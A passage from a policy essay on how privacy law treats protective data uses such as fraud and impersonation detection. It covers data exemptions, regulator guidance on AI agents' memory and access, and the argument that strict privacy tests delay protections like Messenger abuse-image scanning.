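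Other lawmakers have loosened data rules for protective uses. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists recognised legitimate interests, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company relying on one of these no longer has to weigh it against people's rights, though the processing must still be necessary. In Texas, an AI law in force since January 2026 exempts systems for preventing fraud, identity theft and harassment from the state's biometric consent rules. Facebook's impersonation alert might now qualify, in which case the law behind Meta's $1.4 billion settlement would no longer require consent for it.

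Such exemptions make sense because a fraudster will not consent to detection. But they depend on the purpose the company states, and the Twitter and Onavo cases show that a company can have a genuine protective purpose and a commercial one at the same time. An exemption would be safer if it ended as soon as the company used the data for anything other than protection.

### Guidance on memory and agents

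Regulators have so far offered more advice than rulings on assistants that remember and act. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI warns companies against defining an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers any task. It also lists the risk that agents will process more personal information than a task needs. Both warnings apply to an agent that has access to a whole mailbox just to help with bills.

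Spain's data protection agency followed in February with guidance that treats an agent's memory as a separate risk. It recommends separating memories that serve different purposes and limiting how long the agent keeps them. For example, a company could keep information from a user's medical questions out of the assistant's shopping suggestions, which would give users more control than a single switch for all memory.

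Singapore's framework for agentic AI, also from January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access before deployment and to require human approval at important points. It also notes that people may come to trust the agent too readily. This advice is largely consistent with the companies' argument that constant prompts are poor protection.

As a first step, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and what they do with personal information from conversations. It can use such orders to obtain figures that companies don't publish, such as how often a safeguard fails.

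### The objection that strict tests delay protection

Technology companies object that strict privacy rules can keep people from getting protection they need. Meta's face-matching system for detecting celebrity scams reached the UK and the EU five months after its first tests elsewhere. If the system works, some Europeans probably lost money to scams it would have stopped.

The best evidence for the objection comes from messaging. In December 2020, EU confidentiality rules began to cover services such as Facebook Messenger, and Facebook stopped scanning Europeans' messages for child sexual abuse images. The US organisation that collects reports of such images said EU-related reports fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. The fall mostly represents abuse that went undetected, rather than a drop in abuse. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 so that companies could resume scanning.

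That example is a stronger argument against a blanket rule than against a necessity test. Facebook had to stop this kind of scanning because the new rules made no exception for it. Under a necessity test, Facebook could have argued that no less intrusive method would find the same images.

Delay also matters less when a company can offer a narrower version in the meantime. Meta could have begun verifying advertisers in Europe within weeks while it waited to match faces there. Companies do not always use the time that lighter rules give them. Rite Aid, for example, ran its system for almost eight years, which was ample time to measure its false matches.

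Regulators could reduce the delay by letting a company launch the narrow version immediately and asking for evidence only on the extra capability. In the photo alert example, the network could start looking for copied pictures on the first day. It could then test face matching with volunteers, using their own pictures in place of impersonators' pictures, before it analysed the face of anyone who had not agreed.
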